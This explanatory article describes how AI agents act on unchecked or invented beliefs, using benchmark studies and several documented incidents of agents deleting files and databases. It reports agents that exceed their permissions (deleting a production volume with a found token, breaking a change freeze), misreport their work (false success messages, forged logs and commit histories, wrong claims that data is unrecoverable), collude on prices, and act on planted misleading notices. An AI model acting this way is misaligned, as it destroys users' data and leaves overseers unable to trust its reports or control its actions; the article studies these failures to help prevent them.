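# Consequential actions that AI agents take on unverified or hallucinated beliefs

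## What it means for an agent to act on an unchecked belief

An AI agent is a large language model, a program trained to produce text, that works in a loop and acts through tools. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can also look up an order, edit a file, send an email or pay out a refund, because the software around the model (the harness) passes its requests to other programs and brings back the results. Each of these actions has premises, which are claims about the world that must be true for the action to be right. For example, a refund for a duplicate charge is right only if the charge is a duplicate. An agent can act on a premise without checking it, and sometimes the premise is false.

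### The agent loop

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's customer-service agent that she was charged twice for one order, and asks for the second charge back. The harness gives the model her message, the shop's instructions, and a list of tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a request for her recent charges. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model's next step might be another lookup, the refund, a question to the customer, or a closing message. This continues until the agent stops or the harness ends the run.

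*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), models the agent's loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step *t*, the world is in a true state *s*ₜ, which the agent never observes directly. The agent uses its partial observations so far to form a "belief state" *b*ₜ, its current picture of the world. It plans and acts on *b*ₜ, but the effect of its action depends on *s*ₜ. The next observation updates the belief state to *b*ₜ₊₁, and the loop repeats. When *b*ₜ and *s*ₜ differ on a point that matters, the agent can reason correctly and still do the wrong thing.

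Agents also need to check the results that tools return. A refund tool may report a timeout even though the money has already been sent. If the agent assumes the refund failed and tries again, the customer gets two refunds. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) addresses this failure and proposes checking the state of the world before any retry.

### Consequential and irreversible actions

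*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines a consequential action as a tool call that changes the state of an application or has effects outside it. Payments, refunds, deletions, edits to records and sent messages all qualify. Looking up a charge does not, because it changes nothing.

An irreversible action is a consequential action that nobody can undo, or that can be undone only with great effort or expense. Reversibility is a matter of degree. The shop can reverse a changed address in seconds. It can ask for a mistaken refund back, but it may not get it. It cannot recover a deleted record that has no backup. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds that an early irreversible action in a multi-step task also limits which later corrections are possible, so its consequences include everything the agent builds on it. The paper also points out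 that an agent usually goes ahead silently, leaving no record of what it did not know and therefore no point at which a person could have stepped in.

### In what sense an agent believes something

The word "belief" needs some care when applied to a language model. An agent can show that it holds a premise by stating it ("C2 is a duplicate of C1") or by taking an action that presupposes it. For example, refunding charge C2 as a duplicate presupposes that C2 is one, even if the agent never wrote that down.

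Neither kind of evidence settles whether the model has a mind, so the philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour fits the interpretation that it believes it, whether or not it really does.

Some experimental evidence supports ascribing beliefs to models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 different questions about each of 500 cases, in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a single degree of belief per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the others well, ranking 80 to 95% of pairs of outcomes in the right order. Weaker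 models were much less predictable. These were all one-off decisions about a yes-or-no unknown, which are very different from an hour of tool use. A further experiment, on two models, is more relevant to agents. When a model reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in its stated probability came from which piece of reasoning it had just written. The same model may therefore treat a charge as a duplicate in one run and not in the next, so it is safer to ascribe the belief to the run than to the model.

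The belief a model states can also differ from the one its choices imply. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the decision helps predict the true diagnosis even when the stated probability is known, it drew on information that the statement left out. They found such a discrepancy, though it was small in the strongest models. An agent's log shows what information it had and what it did but, as Lin, Cao and colleagues stress, it does not show what the model relied on internally.

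### Calibration

Beliefs come in degrees, and calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims are true. It can't be judged from a single case. Suppose the agent handles 100 complaints about double charges and reports 90% confidence each time that the charge is a duplicate. If 90 of the charges are duplicates, the agent is well calibrated. If only 60 are, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

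Agents on long tasks tend to be badly overconfident about whether they will succeed. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through a task gave themselves a 77% chance of success on average, but 31% of the runs succeeded. The expected calibration error, which groups the runs by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and success, was 0.46. This almost exactly equals the difference between the two averages, so the agents must have been overconfident at practically every level of confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that fetch evidence, such as search, tend to make agents severely overconfident, while tools that verify an answer keep confidence closer to actual performance.

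An agent can be well calibrated without checking anything. If nine in ten customers who complain of a double charge are right, an agent that assigns every complaint a 90% probability of being right is perfectly calibrated, even if it never opens a record. But if it then refunds everyone, ten in every hundred refunds will be mistakes that checking the customer's record might have prevented.

### Four versions of one refund

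Lin, Cao and colleagues use a refund like this one as their running example. The customer's account shows two charges of $49.99, C1 and C2. Before refunding C2, the agent has to establish that it is the charge the customer means, that it duplicates C1, that it is still eligible for a refund, and that the amount is right. Whether the agent checked is separate from whether C2 is a duplicate, so there are four possible cases.

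| | C2 is a duplicate | C2 paid for a second order |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent opened C2's record** | Checked and true: the record shows the same order as C1, and the refund is right. | Checked and false: the record shows the wrong order number, and the agent refunds a valid charge. |
| **The agent took the customer's word** | Unchecked and true: the refund is right, by luck. | Unchecked and false: the agent refunds a valid charge that one lookup would have exposed. |

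If the record is misleading, the agent has checked and the money is still lost. Whether it should have looked further depends on what else it could have checked. A second lookup would have exposed the error if the warehouse system lists two parcels, but not if every record has the same mistake. Whether the agent is to blame is a separate question. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) gave question-answering agents false evidence through their normal tools. In some runs the false evidence continued throughout, and in others it appeared only early on and good evidence was available later. The main danger was misleading evidence that persisted and left the agent no way to recover.

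An action is supported only if the agent established every required premise, for the right object, before it acted. An unsupported action can still be correct by luck. Suppose the agent opens the record of C1, reads $49.99, and refunds $49.99 on C2. The amount is correct, but the agent never established it, because a fact about one charge is not evidence about another. Whether a claim is sufficient evidence also depends on its source. If the shop's own billing staff tell the agent that C2 is a duplicate and ask it to refund the charge, that instruction may be all the evidence it needs. The same claim from a customer, who stands to gain $49.99, is not enough where the shop's rules call for a check.

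*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of agents acting on unchecked beliefs that turn out to be true. In the first, an airline lets passengers cancel within 24 hours of booking, and an agent cancels a reservation without opening it because the customer says she booked that morning. In the second, a customer making a clinic appointment mentions being a Gold member, and nearly every agent works out the price without looking up the membership. Both end well if the customer is honest, but the same behaviour costs the company money if the customer lies.

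### What an outcome score misses

Most tests of agents compare the final state of a database with the correct one. This score distinguishes the columns of the table above but not the rows. The lucky refund passes along with the careful one, and the agent misled by a bad record fails along with the agent that never checked. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that the database tasks in AgentBench, a well-known benchmark, give an agent that guesses a record's ID the same credit as one that verified it, provided the final table matches.

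Runs that end correctly can still contain unchecked changes. Rabinovich and colleagues reexamined airline runs in which the agent had changed something and the final state was correct. In 8 to 17% of them, depending on the model, the agent had made a change without ever obtaining the information that the airline's policy required. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counted individual changes instead of whole runs and found higher rates. For a standard agent, 25.4% of the changes in successful airline runs and 47.6% of those in successful retail runs lacked a required lookup.

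Checking only the database also misses false messages, because an agent can leave every record correct while telling the customer something untrue. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and classifies as "corrupt" 27 to 78% of the successes that a customer-service benchmark reported. That range is not a rate of unchecked premises, since it also includes unanswered questions and ignored preferences, and another language model did the judging.

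### Unverified, false and hallucinated

"Unverified," "false" and "hallucinated" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A belief is unverified if the agent had not established it from its instructions or observations before acting on it. It is false if it does not match the facts. It is hallucinated if the model invented it or if it contradicts what the model was shown.

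The refund example shows how unverified, false and hallucinated beliefs differ. If the agent accepts the customer's word, its belief is unverified but not hallucinated, since a person supplied it, and it may be true. If the agent opens a record with the wrong order number, its belief is false, but neither unverified nor hallucinated. If the agent opens no record and writes "the billing record confirms that C2 is a duplicate", it has invented the confirmation. The belief is then hallucinated, though C2 may still be a duplicate. Hallucinated beliefs are always unverified, because inventing a confirmation doesn't verify anything, but many unverified beliefs are ordinary assumptions that the model got from someone else.

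Usage in the literature is looser. Lin, Ning and colleagues define agent hallucinations as "fictitious or erroneous operations" that arise from overconfident behaviour at any stage of the loop, which covers a large share of agent errors. They also report a distinction from earlier work on text generation that is more useful for tracing a particular error. Output that conflicts with real-world facts is a failure of factuality, and output that departs from what the user supplied is a failure of faithfulness. The invented billing record is a failure of faithfulness regardless of the facts about C2.

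### Three gaps that should stop an action

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian name three conditions under which an agent should hold back its next tool call, and each has its own remedy.

A specification gap occurs when a request omits information that the tool requires. For example, someone might tell a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah, how much or why. The agent should ask for exactly those details, regardless of the model's confidence.

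A verification gap is a premise that the agent has not confirmed. The agent may be guessing about the current state, or it may be unable to tell whether its last action worked. It should make one limited check and continue if that settles the matter. Otherwise, it should hand the decision to a person.

An agent has an authority gap when its facts are correct and the next step is clear, but nobody has approved that step. The agent should prepare the action, state exactly what will change, and wait for approval. Company policy should specify which actions need approval, since a model can misjudge which ones are sensitive.

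The discussion below covers the verification gap, which is not sharply separated from the specification gap. When an agent fills in a missing detail itself, such as by picking one of the two Sarahs, it turns a specification gap into an unverified belief about which one the manager meant.

Disobedience differs from acting on an unchecked belief because the disobedient agent has the information it needs. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work under a long company handbook, includes examples of both failures. In some failed runs, the agent carried out the required check, retrieved every fact it needed for the right decision, and then acted against the result, so more checking would not have helped. In others, it skipped the check and carried on as if the check had passed, which is a verification gap. The final action can look the same in both cases, so the full log is needed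 to tell them apart.

The false premise an agent acts on can come from an attacker. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes an agent instructed to upload a payment report to a certain address. A planted notice claims that the address is out of date and names another one, and the agent sends the report to the new address even though the original still works. Keeping such notices away from agents is a job for security. But Sheng and colleagues test whether the agent acted on a plausible claim that it could have checked against the current facts, and the same test would apply if the notice were merely old. Without an attacker, an unchecked belief can come from a stale file, a customer's honest mistake or the model's own guess.

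## How false beliefs enter an agent's picture of the world

When a language model's input doesn't settle a question, the model can still produce a likely answer, which reads the same whether it is a guess or a fact. Some of an agent's false beliefs start this way. Others come from text that was already wrong or had lost information before it reached the model. The table sorts these beliefs into six routes, each of which has its own easy check, and gives examples from the online shop's refund agent.

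| Route | What the agent has | What it infers | What would have caught the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Invention** | A form that asks for a receipt number | A number in the usual format | Searching the records for that number |
| **Reading a name as a description** | A folder called "test_orders" | The folder holds no real orders | Opening the folder |
| **Out-of-date source** | A saved note that refunds are open for 60 days | The limit is still 60 days | Reading the current policy |
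| **Assumed success** | A refund call that it has just sent | The customer has her money | Looking up the status of the refund |
| **Another agent's claim** | A message that C2 duplicates C1 | C2 duplicates C1 | Opening C2's record |
| **Shortened history** | A summary that mentions "the duplicate charge" | Somebody confirmed the duplicate | Going back to the original message, in which the customer only said so |

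The routes can also combine. An agent may invent a confirmation, save it in a memory file, and weeks later pass it to another agent as fact.

### Inventing an object, a result or an identifier

Most controlled evidence on agents making things up comes from situations where the agent lacks something it needs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, ran agents in six existing test environments and looked for the steps where they tended to make things up. They saved everything the model could read at such a step, gave the same input to a range of models, and asked only for the next action. Another model, o4-mini, then judged whether that action was faithful to the task instructions, the history of the run and what the agent could currently observe.

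In one case, the agent has asked a colleague for a meeting's attendee list, and the colleague asks which department organised the meeting. The agent's input doesn't include this information. DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was Engineering, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user.

Models that completed the whole test had hallucination rates of 29 to 44%. The rates rose to between 41 and 65% when the user's goal was impossible, for instance because the page lacked the necessary button. The researchers picked these decision points for being risky, so the rates don't show how often agents invent things in ordinary work. The judge also agreed with human raters only about 76% of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are out of date.

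Models that plan for robots have the same weakness. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a household instruction and a list of the objects in the room, and asked for the goals a robot should pursue. They then introduced mismatches between the instruction and the room. Some of the 2,574 test items mentioned an object that wasn't there, some removed an object that the task needed, some renamed objects with synonyms, and some swapped in an unrelated room. Synonyms caused the least trouble and unrelated rooms the most. With the original prompts, 1.5% of the objects that Llama 3.3 70B named were absent from the room, compared with 37.6% in the unrelated rooms. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share rose from 0 to 6%. These are older models too.

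Comparing the plan with the list of objects in the prompt would have caught every invented object. But it would have missed a subtler error, in which models told to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there planned to turn on the shower instead. The shower existed, but the plan relied on the false premise that it could stand in for a washing machine.

Agents sometimes invent the records that a person would use to check their work. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures by coding assistants, reports forged terminal logs. It also describes an agent that crashed a program and then produced a false commit history (the record of who changed which file), although a single command would have shown the real one.

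### Inferring content or scope from a name

A directory listing shows an agent the names of files but not their contents. The model has seen many files with similar names, so it has a good idea of what to expect and may not read them. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failed runs by a GPT-5-mini agent on each of two tests, AppWorld (which simulates everyday apps, such as those for payments and shopping) and ALFWorld (a text version of household chores). In 11 of the AppWorld failures and 8 of the ALFWorld failures, the agent changed something before getting the information it needed to make the change. Sometimes the agent found the right note or record but wrote code for the format it expected without opening it. Sixty failures by one small model are too few to estimate how often this happens.

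An agent may not notice a wrong guess about scope, whereas a wrong guess about format usually makes the code crash or return nothing. If an agent deletes a folder called "tmp_exports" that holds the only copy of last year's invoices, it sees no error. The agent can list the contents first with one call. For a shared disk or an access key, it also has to look up what else depends on it, since the contents don't show that.

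### Relying on an out-of-date note or page

Many agents keep memory files, which are notes for their own later sessions. A note can be correct when the agent writes it and wrong a month later, with nothing in the file to show that it is out of date. Web pages, handover documents and saved error reports can become outdated in the same way.

EnvTrustBench, built by Sheng and colleagues, tests whether agents act on misleading claims. Each of its 55 cases has a true state of affairs, a right action, a misleading claim that supports a wrong action, and at least one check the agent could run to expose the claim. The agent fails if it ends up taking the wrong action.

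In one case, the agent has a saved note that an old address for exporting reports kept working while the new one failed, but the job request and the current registry both list the new address. In another, the agent is given guidance to reset the cache and output directories, with the claim that the approved cleanup won't free enough disk space. The agent only has to read the cleanup policy and the disk-usage report to check that claim.

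Across 14 combinations of recent models and harnesses, agents took the wrong action in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had the lowest error rate, at 55.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw had the highest, at 96.4%. GPT-5.5 in Codex had an error rate of 88.7%.

Even with the best combination, careful checking in one kind of task evidently didn't carry over to another. The agent made no errors in 25 runs on whether a database migration could go ahead. In one of those cases, a downloaded script contained a statement that the migration should start, and running it would have written that decision into the agent's output file. The agent read the script without running it, saw what it would do, and checked the approval records, which did not support going ahead. Yet the same agent chose the wrong ledger in all 25 runs of a billing task, even though a registry listed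 the right one.

Sheng and colleagues stress that the 83% does not estimate how often agents go wrong in real use. Every case contains a misleading claim, and they used the results of each round to guide the writing of the next. The agents also recorded their decisions in a file rather than carrying them out on a live system. Separately, Sheng and colleagues read the source code of four open-source harnesses and found that all four could hold back a command until someone approved it, but none could enforce a check on where a piece of evidence came from or how old it was.

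### Assuming that an earlier step worked

An agent that has just issued a command may act on the result it expects instead of the actual result. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, an agent at a simulated software company has to message several employees about their passwords. After messaging Mike Chen, it tries to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click command is malformed and the chat with Mike stays open. The agent then sends Mark's password to Mike, even though the text it has just read names Mike as the chat partner. In cases like this, where the environment had not changed as expected, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong 21% of the time and the weakest models 56%.

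*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which the agent needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, although checking the message's recipient once would have ended the wait.

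In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families for what he calls false success, where a failed run ends with a message such as "your refund has been processed". False success made up 45 to 48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of things. This suggests that a second observer helps, although telecom tasks differ in other ways and produced only 15 such cases. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to argue that the action should have worked, instead of checking whether it had.

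These figures are shares of failures; false success occurred in about 6% of all 9,876 runs. Advani based the labels on the wording of the last message and a wrong final state, so they may include agents that truthfully reported making the wrong change. On AppWorld, 75.8% of failures with an explicit status report were false successes, but the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old. The typical pattern there was a series of lookups followed by a report of success, so the agent had often never issued the command. *From Language to Action* (2026) found a similar gap between believed and actual success in simulated robots.

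The obvious remedy is to read the tool's reply, or receipt. An experiment on AppWorld by Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, shows how much agents depend on receipts. They froze an agent just after it had written to a database, then independently varied whether the receipt reported success or failure and whether the database contained the write. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over and tried to finish the task.

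| Tasks completed | Write missing from the database | Write present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| **Receipt reports success** | 28% | 49% |
| **Receipt reports failure** | 45% | 38% |

The true receipt gives the better result in both columns. False reports of failure also led to duplicates. When the step had already added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. For the shop's agent, a duplicate would be a second refund. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because only the failure receipt explicitly stated that no data had changed.

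False receipts may be rare. In the runs these tasks came from, all 72 writes with a success receipt had taken effect. A true receipt for the wrong content is a more common problem. Pakhomov and colleagues also used AgentCE-Bench, a test in which agents fill in a grid such as a weekly plan. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished, the grid held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as stored. The receipt didn't show whether the value was right, so the agent had to check it against the requirements.

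### Passing on another agent's claim

When agents work in a team, one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, often without the evidence behind it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the receiving agents then use a false claim as a premise, how repetition reinforces it, and how stored copies bring it back later.

Repetition misleads because agreement among agents is evidence only if they checked separately. Suppose three agents each conclude that charge C2 is a duplicate, each is right 80% of the time, and duplicates are as common as valid charges. If each opened the record and their errors are independent, the probability that C2 is a duplicate is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%. If two of them relied on the first one's message, the probability is still 80%. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026)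 warns against confusing agreement with correctness. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats a group as stuck when adoption of the false claim across the agents rises above a set threshold and stays there for several rounds.

Wang and colleagues traced how errors moved through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 26% of the runs, the first error came from an agent making something up, and in 11% it came from an agent misreading or dropping an observation. In the largest group, 42%, it was a bad decision made with adequate information. Errors commonly moved from one agent's belief to a message, and then to an action.

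In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only 7 of these. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

These numbers have several limitations. A single language model labelled the runs, no human checked its consistency, and the runs come from collections published in 2025. The sample also includes only failures, which leaves out any team that noticed the contradiction and recovered, so the study can't show how often teams ignore such evidence overall.

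### Losing facts when the history gets shorter

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the harness drops or summarises the older parts, which is called compaction. Work handed to another agent often comes with a similar summary. A summary can easily turn "the customer says it is a duplicate" into "it is a duplicate", because the difference is only a few words. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) found that memory notes written by five small open models stated an unverified authorization as fact in 36 to 90% of cases.

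A summary can also leave out a mistake whose effects remain. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this at 319 points on AgentCE-Bench where an agent had stored a wrong value. They kept the grid the same, changed only the history, and measured how many of the next few unfinished squares a new model got right.

With the history unchanged, the figure was 50%. When Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the mistaken step so that the agent appeared to have stored the right value, it fell to 44%. When they kept the mistake and added a truthful note giving the right value, it rose to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. Seeing the right value was not enough to raise the figure, since it was visible in both the rewritten history and the truthful note. Most of the drop with the rewritten history came from other squares, which the researchers can't explain. The rest may have occurred because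 the rewritten history marks the square as done and the model doesn't go back to it.

The rewritten history matters more for real systems than the note does. Software that shortens a history seldom has the right value to put in such a note, but it can easily record a failed attempt as a completed step. The experiment used edits made by hand, not by a working compaction system. Reading back the value in the grid would have shown that the history was false.

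Keeping some of the evidence with the summary may help. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents with false complaints about correct work. Agents damaged the work more often when they had just finished it than when they had taken it over with saved evidence that it was correct, as an agent might after a compaction or handoff.

### How one false premise compounds

A false belief does more harm when the agent uses it to interpret what happens next. The best-known example comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders goods by email and has a second agent stock the machine. It gets an email when the goods arrive, some days after the order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, but its shortest run went badly wrong after about 18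 simulated days.

The agent believed that its orders had arrived when they hadn't, and it told the second agent to stock the machine. This produced errors because there was nothing to stock, and the agent treated them as a system failure. It also misremembered the rules, thinking that ten days without sales would end the business, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for emergency contacts, wrote to an executive team about imminent collapse, and announced that it was closing the business. The simulation had no option to close the business, so the daily $2 charge continued. The charge made no sense to the agent, which believed the business was closed, and it tried to contact the FBI.

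The agent had a tool for checking the storage inventory, and using it would have exposed the first mistake. Later, the stocking errors suggested that the goods weren't there, and the fee suggested that the business was still open, but the agent interpreted both to fit what it already believed. Running out of memory was probably not the cause, since Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's context filled up.

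Models have since become much better at this kind of work, and the test has become harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the successor lasts a simulated year and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds. Andon Labs, the company behind both tests, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 on it. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That report describes a different kind of problem. The models coordinated their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

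In the older multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, errors typically entered about 18% of the way through and surfaced much later. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the false belief. Typically, the agents made a new plan but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

Because those runs all failed, they make compounding look more certain than it is. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took successful question-answering runs, replaced one important tool result with a false or irrelevant one, and left later tool results unaltered. Across 3,175 such runs, 87.5% of those judged still reached the correct answer, mostly without mentioning the bad result. This fits the finding of *Don't Blindly Trust It* that misleading evidence is most dangerous when it persists. But a question-answering agent can drop a false belief without harm at any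 point before its final answer. If an agent has already sent a payment based on a false belief, correcting the belief won't return the money.

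## What happened in documented incidents

Since July 2025, several people have published accounts of AI agents destroying their files or databases. Five of these incidents are documented in enough detail to compare. The accounts come mainly from the people who lost data and from companies whose products the agents used, and both have reasons to emphasise some causes over others.

### Gemini CLI: moving files to a missing folder (July 2025)

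Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, on a Windows computer. He asked it to move the contents of a folder into a new one. By his reconstruction, the agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.

If the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows move command can rename the file instead of moving it. The first move therefore gave a file the name of the missing folder. Each later move gave another file the same name and overwrote the previous one, until only the last file was left.

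The agent searched for the files, could not find them, and told Gupta that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically". He did not report recovering them, though they were only his coding experiments. Listing the parent directory after the first command would have shown that the new folder did not exist. Gupta recommended that agents read back every change they make to a file system.

### Replit: a wrong answer about recovery (July 2025)

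Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business network SaaStr, was using the agent on Replit, an online coding platform, to build an app. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent ran a database command that deleted the live data, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) quotes the agent's admission that it had broken a written rule against making changes without permission.

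The agent disobeyed a rule it knew, but it may also have acted on a false belief that the database was empty. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, it wrote that its queries had come back empty and that it had panicked. If it believed the database was empty, it had no reason to expect data loss. It could have checked by counting the rows and confirming which database it was connected to. However, the only evidence that it held this belief is its own explanation.

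A second false belief is better documented. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, and Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

### PocketOS: a production database deleted from staging (April 2026)

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The company's founder describes what happened next in a post written about 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

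The agent found that some credentials didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send Railway a delete command.

The agent later wrote that it had assumed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, but the volume held the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. The agent could have looked up which service used the volume, read Railway's documentation, or asked Crane. Railway carried out the command immediately, deleting the data and the volume's backups in nine seconds.

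The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers who no longer had accounts in the restored database.

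When Crane wrote his post, Railway couldn't yet tell him whether it could recover the data, but it later recovered it. Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Crane relied on Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any of its own. According to Abdelwahab, the delete command also affected the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane was wrong that three months of reservations were gone, but his statement was reasonable given what he could see.

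Crane and Railway also disagree about the token, which Crane had created to manage web domains. He says that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the broadest scope, though he concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Part of Crane's complaint stands, because Abdelwahab lists no ordinary token limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains.

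Retellings have added errors. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* reports that the developer gave the model access to the production environment and that the agent deleted production code. In Crane's account, the agent found the token by itself, he didn't know what the token allowed, and the agent deleted a database.

### 48,000 files deleted through a Windows link (September 2026)

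A developer told an agent running in Claude Code to modify only a test copy of a Windows project and leave the original alone. The agent wrote and ran a clean-up script. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, the script deleted 48,218 files and damaged the local Git data, the project's record of earlier versions.

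The script was safe only if everything it could reach from the test folder belonged to the copy. Apparently some of it didn't, because of a directory junction, a Windows link that makes a folder stored elsewhere look like an ordinary subfolder. The script didn't recognise the link and deleted files in the original project. Listing any links first, or printing the real location of every file due for deletion, would have exposed the problem. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, adds that the agent deleted data that could have helped reverse the change, so recovery would have depended on copies kept elsewhere.

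It isn't clear that Claude had a false belief about this folder. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, writes that the junction led Claude to misread where the directories ended. But if the error was in the script, Claude may never have considered links. Either way, repeating the instruction to leave the original alone might not have helped, because Claude could have believed it was already obeying. Cross also notes that nobody has independently verified the developer's account.

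### William Baude's lecture notes (November 2026)

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. While he was at lunch, Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes. He later recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Claude also hadn't updated the page numbers. In its message to him, it mentioned one wrong citation and said it had not edited the notes.

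Translations of that message differ on whether Claude thought the loss was permanent. In the Polish version, from PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), the files cannot be restored, while in the Chinese version, from Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), they have not yet been restored. Sina also reports that Claude asked whether Baude could restore them through Dropbox or wanted Claude to try. This makes the Chinese wording more plausible, because Claude would be unlikely to offer to try if it thought the files couldn't be recovered.

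The wrongful deletion is well documented, but it may or may not have involved a false belief, because none of these reports gives the premise Claude acted on. Cross writes that the model version and the interface are not public, and that the cause could be a misread instruction, a bug in the file tools, or permissions broader than Baude intended. Claude might have mistaken the originals for its own working copies, but that is a guess. Comparing the list of files to be deleted with the request would have been enough to prevent the deletion, because changing page numbers doesn't require deleting anything.

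Two other reported cases look more like errors about what a folder contained. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook the user's home directory, where personal files are kept, for a temporary backup and wiped it to undo an earlier error. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss of the directory to a clash between variables.

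### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would be limited to staging, had verified nothing, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this as an admission "on the record", but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warns that details reported by the chatbot itself should be treated with skepticism.

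The model wrote its explanation when its input already included the delete command, the news of what had been lost, and an angry user's question that presupposed a mistake. A different model given the same log could have written much the same confession, so it is weak evidence about what the first model represented when it sent the command.

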